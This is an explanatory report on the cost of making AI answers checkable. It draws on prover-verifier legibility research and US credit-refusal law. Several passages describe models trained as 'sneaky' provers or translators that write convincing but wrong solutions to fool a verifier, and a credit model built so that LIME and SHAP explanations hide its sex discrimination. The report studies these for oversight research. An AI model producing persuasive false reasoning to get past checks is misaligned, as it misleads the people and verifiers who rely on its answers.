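# Can regulation and customer demand pay for AI answers that are easier to check but less accurate?

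## What checkable answers cost, and when a buyer would pay

A checkable answer is one whose correctness a person or a weaker computer system can test from what it contains, without solving the problem again. A total, for example, is checkable only if it comes with its working. Checkability matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because people now use large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply, for work where an unnoticed mistake can lose money or harm someone. A loan officer or doctor using such a model has to decide whether to rely on its answer, often with little time.

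Training a model to give checkable answers can make it less accurate. In the first experiment to measure this effect, a model trained only to give correct answers solved about 80% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained to give answers that were both correct and checkable solved about 60%. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

A developer that sells checkable but less accurate answers may lose customers to a competitor whose answers are more accurate. But a law may require checkable answers, a government may require them in its contracts, and a private buyer with much to lose from a mistake may prefer them. Whether any of these could make developers accept lower accuracy depends first on how much accuracy is lost and whether developers can avoid losing it.

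### Legibility and explainability

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a model's output legible when the reasoning that supports it is clear and easy to check. It distinguishes legibility from explainability, which concerns how the model reached its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

Legibility and explanation can exist separately. A proof is legible because a mathematician can verify it without knowing how its author arrived at it. Even if a bank accurately tells an applicant which facts did most to lower a credit score, the applicant may still be unable to tell whether the score is correct. Kirchner and colleagues argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

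### The prover-verifier experiment

Kirchner and colleagues did their work at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Their method is a game between a "prover", a large model that writes solutions, and a "verifier", a much smaller model that estimates whether a solution is right. A prover is checkable to a verifier, on their definition, when two conditions hold:

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
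- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same family could write.

No real pair of models meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and a public collection of grade-school word problems with known answers, plus 100,000 synthetic problems. In the main run, the verifier's initial training took about a thousandth of the computing power that the prover's did. Half of the problems were used to train the prover and the other half to train the verifier, and each round of training had two phases.

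In the first phase of each round, the researchers trained the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using samples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. In the second phase, they trained the prover by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and a numerical reward strengthens the better ones. The same model played two roles, depending on its instructions. It was rewarded in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did. The researchers then added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so that the same tricks would no longer fool it.

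OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round restates the problem correctly, but multiplies 3 by 5 instead of 3 by 3 to get Shawna's age, then continues smoothly to an answer of 75.

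Some of the lost accuracy may come from how the prover was rewarded, though Kirchner and colleagues did not test this directly. For each problem the prover wrote a batch of solutions, and any solution that the verifier scored at or below the batch average received a flat penalty, whether or not it was correct. This put being convincing ahead of being right. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier then no longer grew steadily harder to fool from round to round.

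The size of the verifier also mattered. Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier was ten times smaller than the one in the main run. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read.

To find out whether people, and not only machines, could check the solutions more easily, the researchers gave solutions to 75 contractors and allowed 45 seconds for each. The contractors judged whether the solution itself was correct, not its final answer. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments. The unconstrained model's solutions had grown long, often solved the same question in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately, and OpenAI says they made nearly twice as many errors. They did better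 with the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, and by the end they did about as well as they had with the original, barely trained model. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

The figures of about 60% and 80% come from Kim and Lee's (2026) description of the earlier result in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. OpenAI describes the same gap as a proportion, saying that checkability training kept half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. Together, the two descriptions would put the starting model's accuracy at around 40%.

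This estimate may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one set of easy problems. The method also needs known answers to train on, which many professional questions lack. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their estimate is too pessimistic, because they required the model to work out its answer and present it in the same text. They suggest letting one model reason however it likes and training a second to write up the result.

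### A separate explainer

Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, tried this with a "translator". It is an example of a separate explainer, a second model or method that turns another model's finished answer into a checkable or explained form.

Kim and Lee first trained a "solver" for correctness alone, then left it fixed and trained a translator to rewrite its working as a clear solution that ends in the same answer. The game with the verifier stayed the same, except that the translator now played both roles. In the faithful role it had to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and in the sneaky role it was given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. The original definition requires a checkable prover to always be right, while theirs requires only that the verifier accept the solutions that are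 right, so a model that makes mistakes can still be checkable. This is closer to what a buyer needs, since every product makes mistakes.

On 1,024 test problems the results were as follows.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness alone | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original method | 22.3% |

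The measured loss of accuracy from legibility fell from 35 points to a tenth of a point, but the experiment doesn't show that the loss has almost vanished in general. The models were small even for the time, with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method differed from the original in its models, training algorithm and instructions, and they stopped it at the fourth round while their own system ran for eight. They also doubt their own explanation of the loss, which is that the original method trains the prover for two aims at once. They say another main cause may be that the prover writes its solution without any private working beforehand. If so, a developer might recover much of the accuracy just by letting the prover think first.

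A more serious gap is that nobody tested whether people could check the translations. The translator kept the solver's answer, but this is not surprising, because its instructions contained that answer and told it to finish with it. One of the samples that Kim and Lee print gives some reason to doubt that the text above the answer helps a reader find mistakes. In this sample, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The fully trained faithful translator works out 42 and then 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The fully trained sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A careful reader can supply the missing addition here, but in a harder problem the missing step could be the one that needed checking.

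### Evidence from larger models

Research on more capable models suggests that making answers easier to check does reduce accuracy, but by varying amounts. The research looks at reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Some developers now hide these traces from customers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer giving up a little performance to make its model's reasoning easier to read. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on hard problems, but the model's reasoning traces were difficult to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance in the company's tests, but it kept the reward because people preferred the more readable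 text.

The first version that DeepSeek trained on readable, conversational examples scored 59.0% on a mathematics competition, down from 77.9% for R1-Zero. The finished R1 reached 79.8% on the same competition, but scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 75.8% for R1-Zero. Too much else changed between versions for these differences to show how much accuracy was lost to legibility, and Guo and colleagues attribute the early fall to the small number of examples. Still, the mathematics scores show that a large loss at one stage of training can be recovered later. Requiring text in a single language is also much less demanding than requiring text that lets a reader find an error.

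Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared models across developers in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models, cut each trace off at successive points, and tested whether weak models could finish the problem from the partial traces. More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, third for accuracy, ranked first, so the relationship is loose. Continuing a solution is also a different skill from finding its mistakes, and Roytburg and colleagues note that researchers define legibility inconsistently.

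Unreadable reasoning does not always make answers more accurate, either. A 2025 paper reported that R1's reasoning traces were often illegible. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test through a different hosting company. The traces were far more readable, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. The paper's author largely conceded that a faulty installation had distorted the original finding.

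The 20-point figure is therefore best treated as an illustration, not a forecast. In early 2025, R1 correctly answered 97.3% of one set of competition mathematics problems, and on tasks like that there are no longer 20 points to lose. Nobody has run a comparable experiment to measure the loss of accuracy on harder work.

### Who might fund the loss

Some argue that regulated or cautious buyers could pay for checkable answers even if they remain somewhat less accurate. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a developer's version of this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that the opacity of models is a legal barrier to their use in some fields, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires decisions to be explainable. Anthropic, he said, would try to sell its research on the inner workings of models to industries that place a premium on explaining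 decisions. If buyers in those industries cannot use an opaque product at any price, a developer with a slightly less accurate but acceptable one has the market to itself.

Amodei proposes to sell explainability, which is insight into how a model works. A bank could buy it and still not receive answers that its staff can check.

The reply to the claim is that a developer who accepts lower performance will lose customers to competitors. Leike (2022) made this argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, two years before he co-authored the prover-verifier experiment. An alignment tax is any extra burden of making an AI system behave as people intend, and Leike divides it into lost performance, development expense, and delay before release. Accuracy lost by making answers easier to check is a performance tax. If two companies have equally capable models and one accepts a loss on some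 task, customers who care about that task have a reason to move to the other. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who reach a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers. He wrote that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear significant taxes unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them.

Leike's evidence for the market effect is thin, as he acknowledges. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had stricter safety limits than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the rivals were more widely used, but the products also differed in other ways. Leike also gives a counterexample. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training, even though the training had made it somewhat worse on standard tests. In separate human evaluations,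 people on average preferred even a small InstructGPT to a model more than a hundred times larger that lacked the training. A product that is easier to use can therefore win customers despite lower test scores, and ease of checking might be a similar advantage.

Leike measures a loss in performance by how much extra computing the weaker system needs to match the stronger one. If the weaker system must always make two attempts and keep the better result, this extra computing is a tax of 100%. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) has since described a similar "monitorability tax", the extra computing and slight loss of capability that come with its proposal to run a smaller model for longer so that others can monitor its reasoning.

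The same calculation applies to a checkable model that is right 60% of the time. If the checker caught every wrong answer and the attempts were independent, two attempts would produce a right answer 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), which is better than the unconstrained model's single attempt. Real attempts are not independent. In Kirchner and colleagues' data, about a third of the problems in each round had 128 sampled solutions that were all correct or all incorrect, and trying again doesn't help on a problem the model always gets wrong. Even so, checkable answers let a buyer recover some of the lost accuracy by paying for more computing.

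A company cannot easily escape the competitive problem alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes responsible development as a possible collective action problem, in which every company would gain if all of them kept to a standard but each has a reason to depart from it. The paper lists market forces, regulation and liability as pressures from outside the industry that can change those reasons. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* reports that the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two approaches to the alignment tax, the extra cost of making AI aligned, which are finding ways to pay it and finding ways to reduce it. Buyers who fund a legibility cost would be an example of the first approach, and a separate explainer would be an example of the second.

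### A break-even model

When would a buyer choose the less accurate product of its own accord? A simple model gives a first answer. Let the net value of one AI answer to the buyer be

N = aV − (1 − a)(1 − d)L − c

Here a is the share of answers that are right, V is the value of a right answer, d is the share of errors that the buyer catches by checking, L is the loss from an error that the buyer misses, and c is the cost of checking. The first term is what the buyer gains from right answers, and the second is the expected loss from missed errors. An error that the buyer catches causes no loss and brings no benefit.

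Set V at 10. Let the unconstrained model be right 80% of the time, with answers so hard to follow that checking costs 2 and catches 30% of the errors. Let the checkable model be right 60% of the time, with checking that costs 1 and catches 90%. Then:

- Unconstrained: N = 8 − (0.2 × 0.7)L − 2 = 6 − 0.14L
- Checkable: N = 6 − (0.4 × 0.1)L − 1 = 5 − 0.04L

The two are equal when L is 10, the same as the value of a right answer. The buyer does better with the checkable model when L is higher and with the unconstrained model when it is lower. Only the accuracy figures come from an experiment. V, d and c are invented, so the example shows how the choice works but can't be used to estimate the break-even point in any real market.

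The unconstrained product's net value to the buyer falls to zero when L is only about 43, while the checkable product stays worth having until L is 125. Optimists have in mind a buyer whose L falls between those values, who would not use the unconstrained model even if it were free.

In this example, however, the checkable model is wrong twice as often as the unconstrained one, so it lets fewer errors through only if its users miss less than half as large a share of them. Users miss 70% of the unconstrained model's errors, so they must miss under 35% of the checkable model's. This means that d, the share they catch, must exceed 0.65. If it doesn't, no value of L makes the checkable model the better purchase. Text that looks orderly but doesn't help readers find more mistakes would fail this test.

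The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which the buyer rejects a right answer, and these could change the result considerably. Suppose readers reject 20% of the unconstrained model's right answers because they cannot follow them, but only 5% of the checkable model's. Before any loss from errors, the unconstrained model is then worth 4.4 and the checkable model 4.7, and the checkable model is worth more at every value of L. If false alarms fell mainly on the checkable model, the comparison would shift toward the unconstrained model.

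L includes only the buyer's losses. When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, much of the harm falls on the applicant, so the lender may have little reason to pay for better checking. Law can change the buyer's choice in two ways. Liability raises L by shifting the harm onto the buyer, while a ban on uncheckable products removes the unconstrained model as an option. Where L is below 10, the ban leaves the buyer worse off, by as much as 1 per answer when an error costs nothing, because it in effect forces the buyer to pay the legibility cost. If the ban binds all developers, it protects them from the competition that Leike describes. These effects don't settle whether such rules serve the public. In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) use a game-theoretic model to dispute the common view that requiring full explanations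 raises social welfare.

A separate explainer changes the comparison more than a ban does. Suppose it keeps the solver's 80% accuracy, lets readers catch 90% of the errors, and brings the total cost of checking, including the second model, to 1.5. Then N = 8 − (0.2 × 0.1)L − 1.5 = 6.5 − 0.02L.

| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | Unconstrained | Checkable | With separate explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
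| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 50 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100 | −8.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The third product beats the other two at every value of L, so both a cautious buyer and a buyer under a ban would choose it. Buyers could then strongly demand checkability, and developers could earn money from it, without anyone accepting a less accurate model. The money would pay for building and running the explainer.

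This result assumes that readers catch 90% of the errors, which Kim and Lee did not test. Because the underlying model is wrong half as often as the checkable one, the explainer is still the best choice at every value of L even if readers catch only 80%. But if the rewritten answers are pleasant to read and their errors are no easier to find, so that d stays at 0.3, the checkable model becomes the better choice again once L passes 15.

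### Four things a buyer may demand

Laws and contracts usually use the words "transparency" or "accountability" rather than "checkable". Those two words can cover four different requirements, for example when a pension office uses an AI system to calculate each retired person's payments.

The office may ask for documentation, which is information about the system as a whole, such as its training data and test results. One common form is the model card, a standard sheet listing a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Documentation helps the buyer estimate a in the formula. It does not help anyone find the mistake in one person's pension, and a developer can write it without changing the model.

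A record of use shows which version of the system ran, on what data, and which official accepted the result. An investigator can use it later to establish responsibility. But it won't help catch an error before it causes harm unless someone also examines the answer at the time.

The office may want an explanation of a decision, such as that a gap in contributions lowered a claimant's pension. A supplier can provide one by using an interpretable model, which is simple or constrained enough that its structure shows how each input affects the result, but the supplier may give up some accuracy. The supplier can also leave its existing model unchanged and compute a post-hoc explanation after the decision, though this may not match how the model worked. The difference is especially important in lending, where a refused applicant is owed reasons.

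Finally, the office may demand a checkable answer. Here that would be a worksheet showing each year's contributions, the rule that applies to them, and the arithmetic, so that an official or the claimant could follow the calculation and find a wrong entry. Of the four requirements, only this one is aimed directly at d and c, and only this one calls for what Kirchner and colleagues measured.

### Four questions for each case

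Evidence that a buyer or a regulator wants "transparent AI" therefore does little to show whether they would accept less accurate answers that are easier to check. To find out, we have to ask four questions about each law, contract or market.

1. What exactly is demanded? If the requirement stops at documentation or a log, developers can meet it with paperwork, however strictly the authorities enforce it.

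2. Who pays? The developer may absorb the expense or charge a higher price. The buyer may pay in staff time spent on checking, or put up with more wrong answers. Some of the burden can also fall on people outside the sale, such as the pension claimant.

3. Did the design of the model change? A supplier who trains a model differently, or replaces it with an interpretable one, has responded in a different way from a supplier who attaches an explainer to an existing product.

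4. Was accuracy lost? To answer this, one needs to compare the checkable product with the best system that the same developer could have offered without the requirement. A low error rate does not settle the matter, because the unconstrained version might have had a lower one. Nor does a high error rate, since the unconstrained version might have been just as bad.

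## Lending in the United States: reasons for refusal and bank model rules

Lenders in the United States had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which sets out what the Act requires in practice. Amodei was referring to this kind of law when he called opacity a legal barrier in mortgage assessment. Because the duty binds all lenders, it also meets Leike's condition that someone hold every competitor to the same standard.

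### What a refused applicant receives

A lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant within 30 days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score.

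The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. In its official interpretation of the rule, it asks lenders for the principal reasons for a refusal and advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If the lender relies on a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored. It must name the principal ones even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repayment, as with the age of a car.

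An applicant can use the notice to find some errors. For example, someone who was refused for a missed payment but has never missed one can look for a mistake in the credit record and dispute it. The notice doesn't include the calculation, though, so the law requires lenders to explain a decision but not to give an answer the applicant can check.

A lender that sends a vague or false notice risks a lawsuit, with punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case on top of the applicant's actual losses. The Act does not penalise a lender merely for refusing someone who would have repaid. The duty to give reasons therefore makes a bad explanation expensive but hardly changes L, the lender's own loss from a wrong answer in the break-even model.

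### Complex algorithms and the withdrawn circulars

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders using complex algorithms must give the same specific reasons for refusal as other lenders, and that they cannot defend themselves by saying that a model is too complicated or too new to understand. On this reading, a lender that cannot work out accurate reasons from a model may not use it to decide on credit.

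The CFPB's sample forms in Regulation B include a checklist of common reasons for refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the agency told lenders not to rely on the checklist when its entries do not accurately and specifically describe the real reason. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of business or goods.

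Both circulars have been withdrawn. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the date for both as May 12, 2025. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* also includes "multiple guidance items" on notices for AI-based refusals among the withdrawals. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, marks only the 2022 circular as withdrawn in its online library, but this is probably an oversight, since Morgan Lewis lists the 2023 circular by name.

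The CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day. It said the withdrawals were not necessarily final and its review would continue, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents.

Regulation B, which the circulars interpret, has not changed on this point. In August 2026, the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, still forbade a lender from simply ticking the closest reason on the form. A lender that considers only references from banks, for example, must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists changes in three other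 areas, including the end of liability for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group.

Lenders are therefore no longer explicitly warned that complexity is no excuse for failing to explain a refusal, but they must still give reasons. They have less reason to fear the CFPB, which had dismissed most of its enforcement actions by mid-2025, according to Morgan Lewis, but refused applicants can still sue.

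### How a score becomes a list of reasons

Lenders have traditionally decided on credit with a scorecard, which gives an applicant points for each of several factors and adds them up. They refuse applicants whose total falls below a cutoff. To find the reasons for a refusal, a lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a reference level and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls.

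Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a lender's reference level may be either the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff or the average points of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Suppose the cutoff is 200 and an applicant scores 155. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
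|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 45 | 50 | 5 | 70 | 25 |
| Share of card limits in use | 15 | 40 | 25 | 50 | 35 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 35 | 10 | 38 | 13 |
| Debt payments relative to income | 50 | 45 | −5 | 52 | 2 |
| Total | 155 | 205 | 50 | 250 | 95 |

Card use is the main reason for refusal whether the lender compares the applicant with the average for applicants near the cutoff or the average for all applicants. The age of the oldest account comes second and missed payments fourth in the first comparison, while missed payments come second in the other. A lender that lists four reasons will name the same four either way. If it lists only two, the second reason will depend on which average it chose, and either notice would be lawful.

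The Fair Credit Reporting Act similarly requires a lender that refuses someone based on a bought-in credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. Companies that sell scores therefore include "reason codes", each standing for a short phrase such as "too many recent applications". A score without usable reason codes would be hard to sell, so score makers have a commercial reason to consider explanations when they design a model.

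The arithmetic in the table works because a scorecard is additive, so each factor contributes its points regardless of the others. Many machine-learning models are not additive. Gradient boosting, a popular method for credit data, builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and the effect of one factor can depend on several others. A lender using such a model can either restrict it during training so that reasons are easier to extract, or train it without restrictions and use a separate method to produce reasons afterwards.

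### Models that move in one direction

The most common restriction is a monotonic constraint. A score f is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with all others fixed, never lowers the score:

f(b, other inputs) ≥ f(a, other inputs) whenever b > a

For inputs that should count against an applicant, such as missed payments, the inequality runs the other way.

An unconstrained model can easily break this rule by accident. If the training data include a few people with seven-year credit histories who defaulted, the model may score seven years below six. The lender might then have to give "length of credit history" as a reason for refusing someone with a seven-year history, even though a shorter history would have scored higher. The notice would be accurate but would mislead anyone who took it as advice.

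In gradient boosting, the software enforces the constraint as it builds each tree. It rejects any split on a constrained input that would give applicants with higher values a lower score, and it limits later branches so that they cannot undo the ordering. For neural networks, which pass inputs through layers of adjustable weights, the developer can restrict the weights or adjust the network until each input moves the score in only one direction.

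Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, launched a neural network called NeuroDecision in 2018. Its patent describes adjusting the network until each input has a monotonic relation to the risk score, then using that relation to produce reason codes. The stated purpose of this design is to meet the legal duty to give reasons for refusal. Staff at the bank Wells Fargo also helped release PiML, a free toolbox for building interpretable models. It includes boosted trees so shallow that each uses only one or two inputs, which lets a reader plot every effect. The release shows that a large lender invested in such models, but not which ones it uses to approve loans.

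Lenders that adopt monotonic constraints do more than the law requires. Regulation B allows a notice to name a factor without saying in which direction it counted, so a lender could comply while using a model that sometimes rewards a shorter credit history. Lenders and score makers also favor the constraints because an erratic score is hard to defend to a customer or an examiner, and because a sudden reversal in a factor's effect usually reflects noise in the data that will not recur.

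A monotonic model can still be complex. The constraint guarantees the direction of each effect but not its size, and a model with a thousand monotonic trees is too large for anyone to read.

### How much accuracy lenders lose

Credit researchers usually measure a model's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

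In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, ran an early test called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It provided data on about 10,000 applicants for credit lines secured on their homes, with 23 inputs for each, and asked entrants to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments and to explain the predictions. For most inputs, FICO's notes on the data already stated whether the risk should rise or fall as the input increased.

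The organisers expected entrants to train an opaque model and then explain it. A team led by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, submitted an interpretable model instead. It sorted the inputs into ten groups, gave each group its own small risk score, and combined these into a final score. A user could trace any prediction back to its parts. The team reported that the model was as accurate as the neural networks they tried. A team from IBM won the challenge with another interpretable model, made of short "if this and that" rules.

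In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) generalized from such results. She argued that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the inputs are already meaningful, as in a credit file. If many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. She added that companies may still prefer opaque models because they can protect them as intellectual property and charge for each prediction. If she is right, buyers who insist on interpretable models lose little or no accuracy, but sellers can no longer keep their models secret.

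The FICO data were a favourable case for this argument. The dataset was small, and FICO had already condensed each applicant's history into well-chosen summaries, so a complex model had little room to improve on a simple one. A lender that feeds thousands of raw bank transactions into a model might lose more accuracy by restricting it to a form that is easy to check.

Koklev (2025) measured the loss from monotonic constraints more directly in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* He trained gradient-boosting models with and without the constraints on five public credit datasets, using three software libraries. The constraints lowered AUC by between roughly zero and 2.9%. The loss was typically under 0.2% on large datasets, and often too small to distinguish from zero. It reached 2% to 3% on smaller datasets where the constraints covered many of the inputs. A 2.9% loss would lower an AUC of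 0.80 to about 0.777.

These figures measure what a lender loses by constraining a boosted model. A lender that returned to a simple scorecard might lose much more. Researchers at the Bank of Spain studied consumer loans from a large Spanish bank and estimated that replacing a form of logistic regression, a standard scorecard method, with gradient boosting could cut the bank's required capital by 12.4% to 17%. But that comparison overstates what a lender loses by giving reasons, because the lender can give them while using a constrained boosted model.

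Small differences in accuracy can also matter at scale. Suppose a lender makes $10 billion of loans a year, 4% of them default, and it recovers half of each, so it loses $200 million. If a constrained model raised defaults by 1%, from 4% to 4.04% of loans, the lender would lose another $2 million a year. It might pass some of that cost on through higher interest rates, and it would probably also refuse some reliable applicants. A large lender would notice the loss but could afford it, and competitors under the same law would face similar costs.

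A legal demand has shaped the design of some lending models, as optimists about regulation hope. This does not show that lenders will accept a large loss of accuracy. The best evidence puts the loss close to zero for large portfolios, and every loss in these results is far smaller than the 20-point gap that Kirchner and colleagues found in school mathematics.

### Explaining an unconstrained model afterwards

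A lender can avoid even this small loss by leaving its model unconstrained and computing a post-hoc explanation for each refusal. Two methods dominate.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, generates hypothetical applicants who differ slightly from the real one and runs the model to score them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving most influence to the applicants closest to the real one. The factors with the largest weights become the explanation. Because LIME generates the hypothetical applicants at random, two runs can give different reasons for the same refusal.

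SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It starts from a reference, such as the average applicant, and switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, recording how much the score changes at each step. The result can depend on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With n inputs, the contribution of input j is

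φ(j) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [score after switching j − score just before switching j]

The number of orders grows so quickly that software normally uses shortcuts or approximations.

For an additive scorecard, SHAP in its usual form gives exactly the shortfalls from the average of all applicants shown in the last column of the table above. On such a model it therefore reproduces a method that the CFPB expressly accepts, but difficulties arise when a model's inputs interact.

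Suppose a model takes off 40 points for several recent credit applications, and 60 points only if an applicant has both heavy card use and a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems scores 100 points lower than someone with none. SHAP averages each problem's effect over every order in which the problems can be added. Whichever of card use and short history is added second accounts for the full 60 points, so SHAP assigns 30 to each. Recent applications get 40 and rank first. Yet the applicant would regain 60 points by reducing card use alone, and only 40 by having no recent applications.

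SHAP correctly divides the shortfall among the model's inputs, but this is a different task from finding the change that would help the applicant most. Regulation B does not specify which of the two makes a reason "principal". The ambiguity remains even though this model already satisfies a monotonic constraint, and only an additive model removes it.

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared popular methods on several kinds of data, including a well-known set of German credit records. The methods frequently disagreed about which inputs mattered most and even about whether an input had raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had seen such disagreements in their work, and many resolved them by habit or personal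 preference, such as trusting the method they knew best. A lender whose methods disagree could choose the explanation that is easiest to defend.

A dishonest lender could also design a model to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that discriminated by sex on the German credit records while its explanations pointed to something harmless. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real people. The model guessed whether each case was real, then used sex to decide the ones it judged real and an innocent factor to decide the rest. The explanations therefore mostly described how it treated artificial cases rather than actual applicants, and an examiner who saw only the explanations could have missed the discrimination. A lender would have to build such a model deliberately, so the experiment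 shows the risk of relying on explanations as evidence of good conduct but does not estimate how often honest explanations are wrong.

In 2022, FinRegLab, a research group that studies financial technology, and a team at Stanford University tested explanation tools from seven companies on credit models. Some tools reliably identified inputs that had contributed to a refusal, including for complex models, but quality varied and no tool did best on every test. A lender can therefore probably get usable reasons for a refusal from such a tool if it first tests the tool on its own model.

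American regulators have neither approved nor forbidden post-hoc methods by name. In 2020 CFPB staff wrote that Regulation B's flexibility about methods could accommodate AI models, and they encouraged lenders to test new ways of finding reasons for refusal. The agency was more cautious in a footnote to its 2022 circular. It noted that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025, so lenders now have to meet Regulation B's general accuracy requirement without official advice on whether their methods pass.

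This leaves developers a cheaper way to comply. They can sell their most accurate model with an explanation tool attached, and the lender pays for the tool and its validation. Kim and Lee's translator has the same commercial appeal.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks also answer to supervisors, whose main concern is that a bad model could endanger the bank. From 2011 the central document was SR 11-7, a letter on "model risk" from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) traces the letter to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had trusted complex models that underestimated how badly losses could coincide.

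SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent experts with the standing to get a model changed. It also called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked. It did not require the model itself to be interpretable. Although SR 11-7 was only guidance, examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). A bank that could not explain a model to its own reviewers had good reason not to use it.

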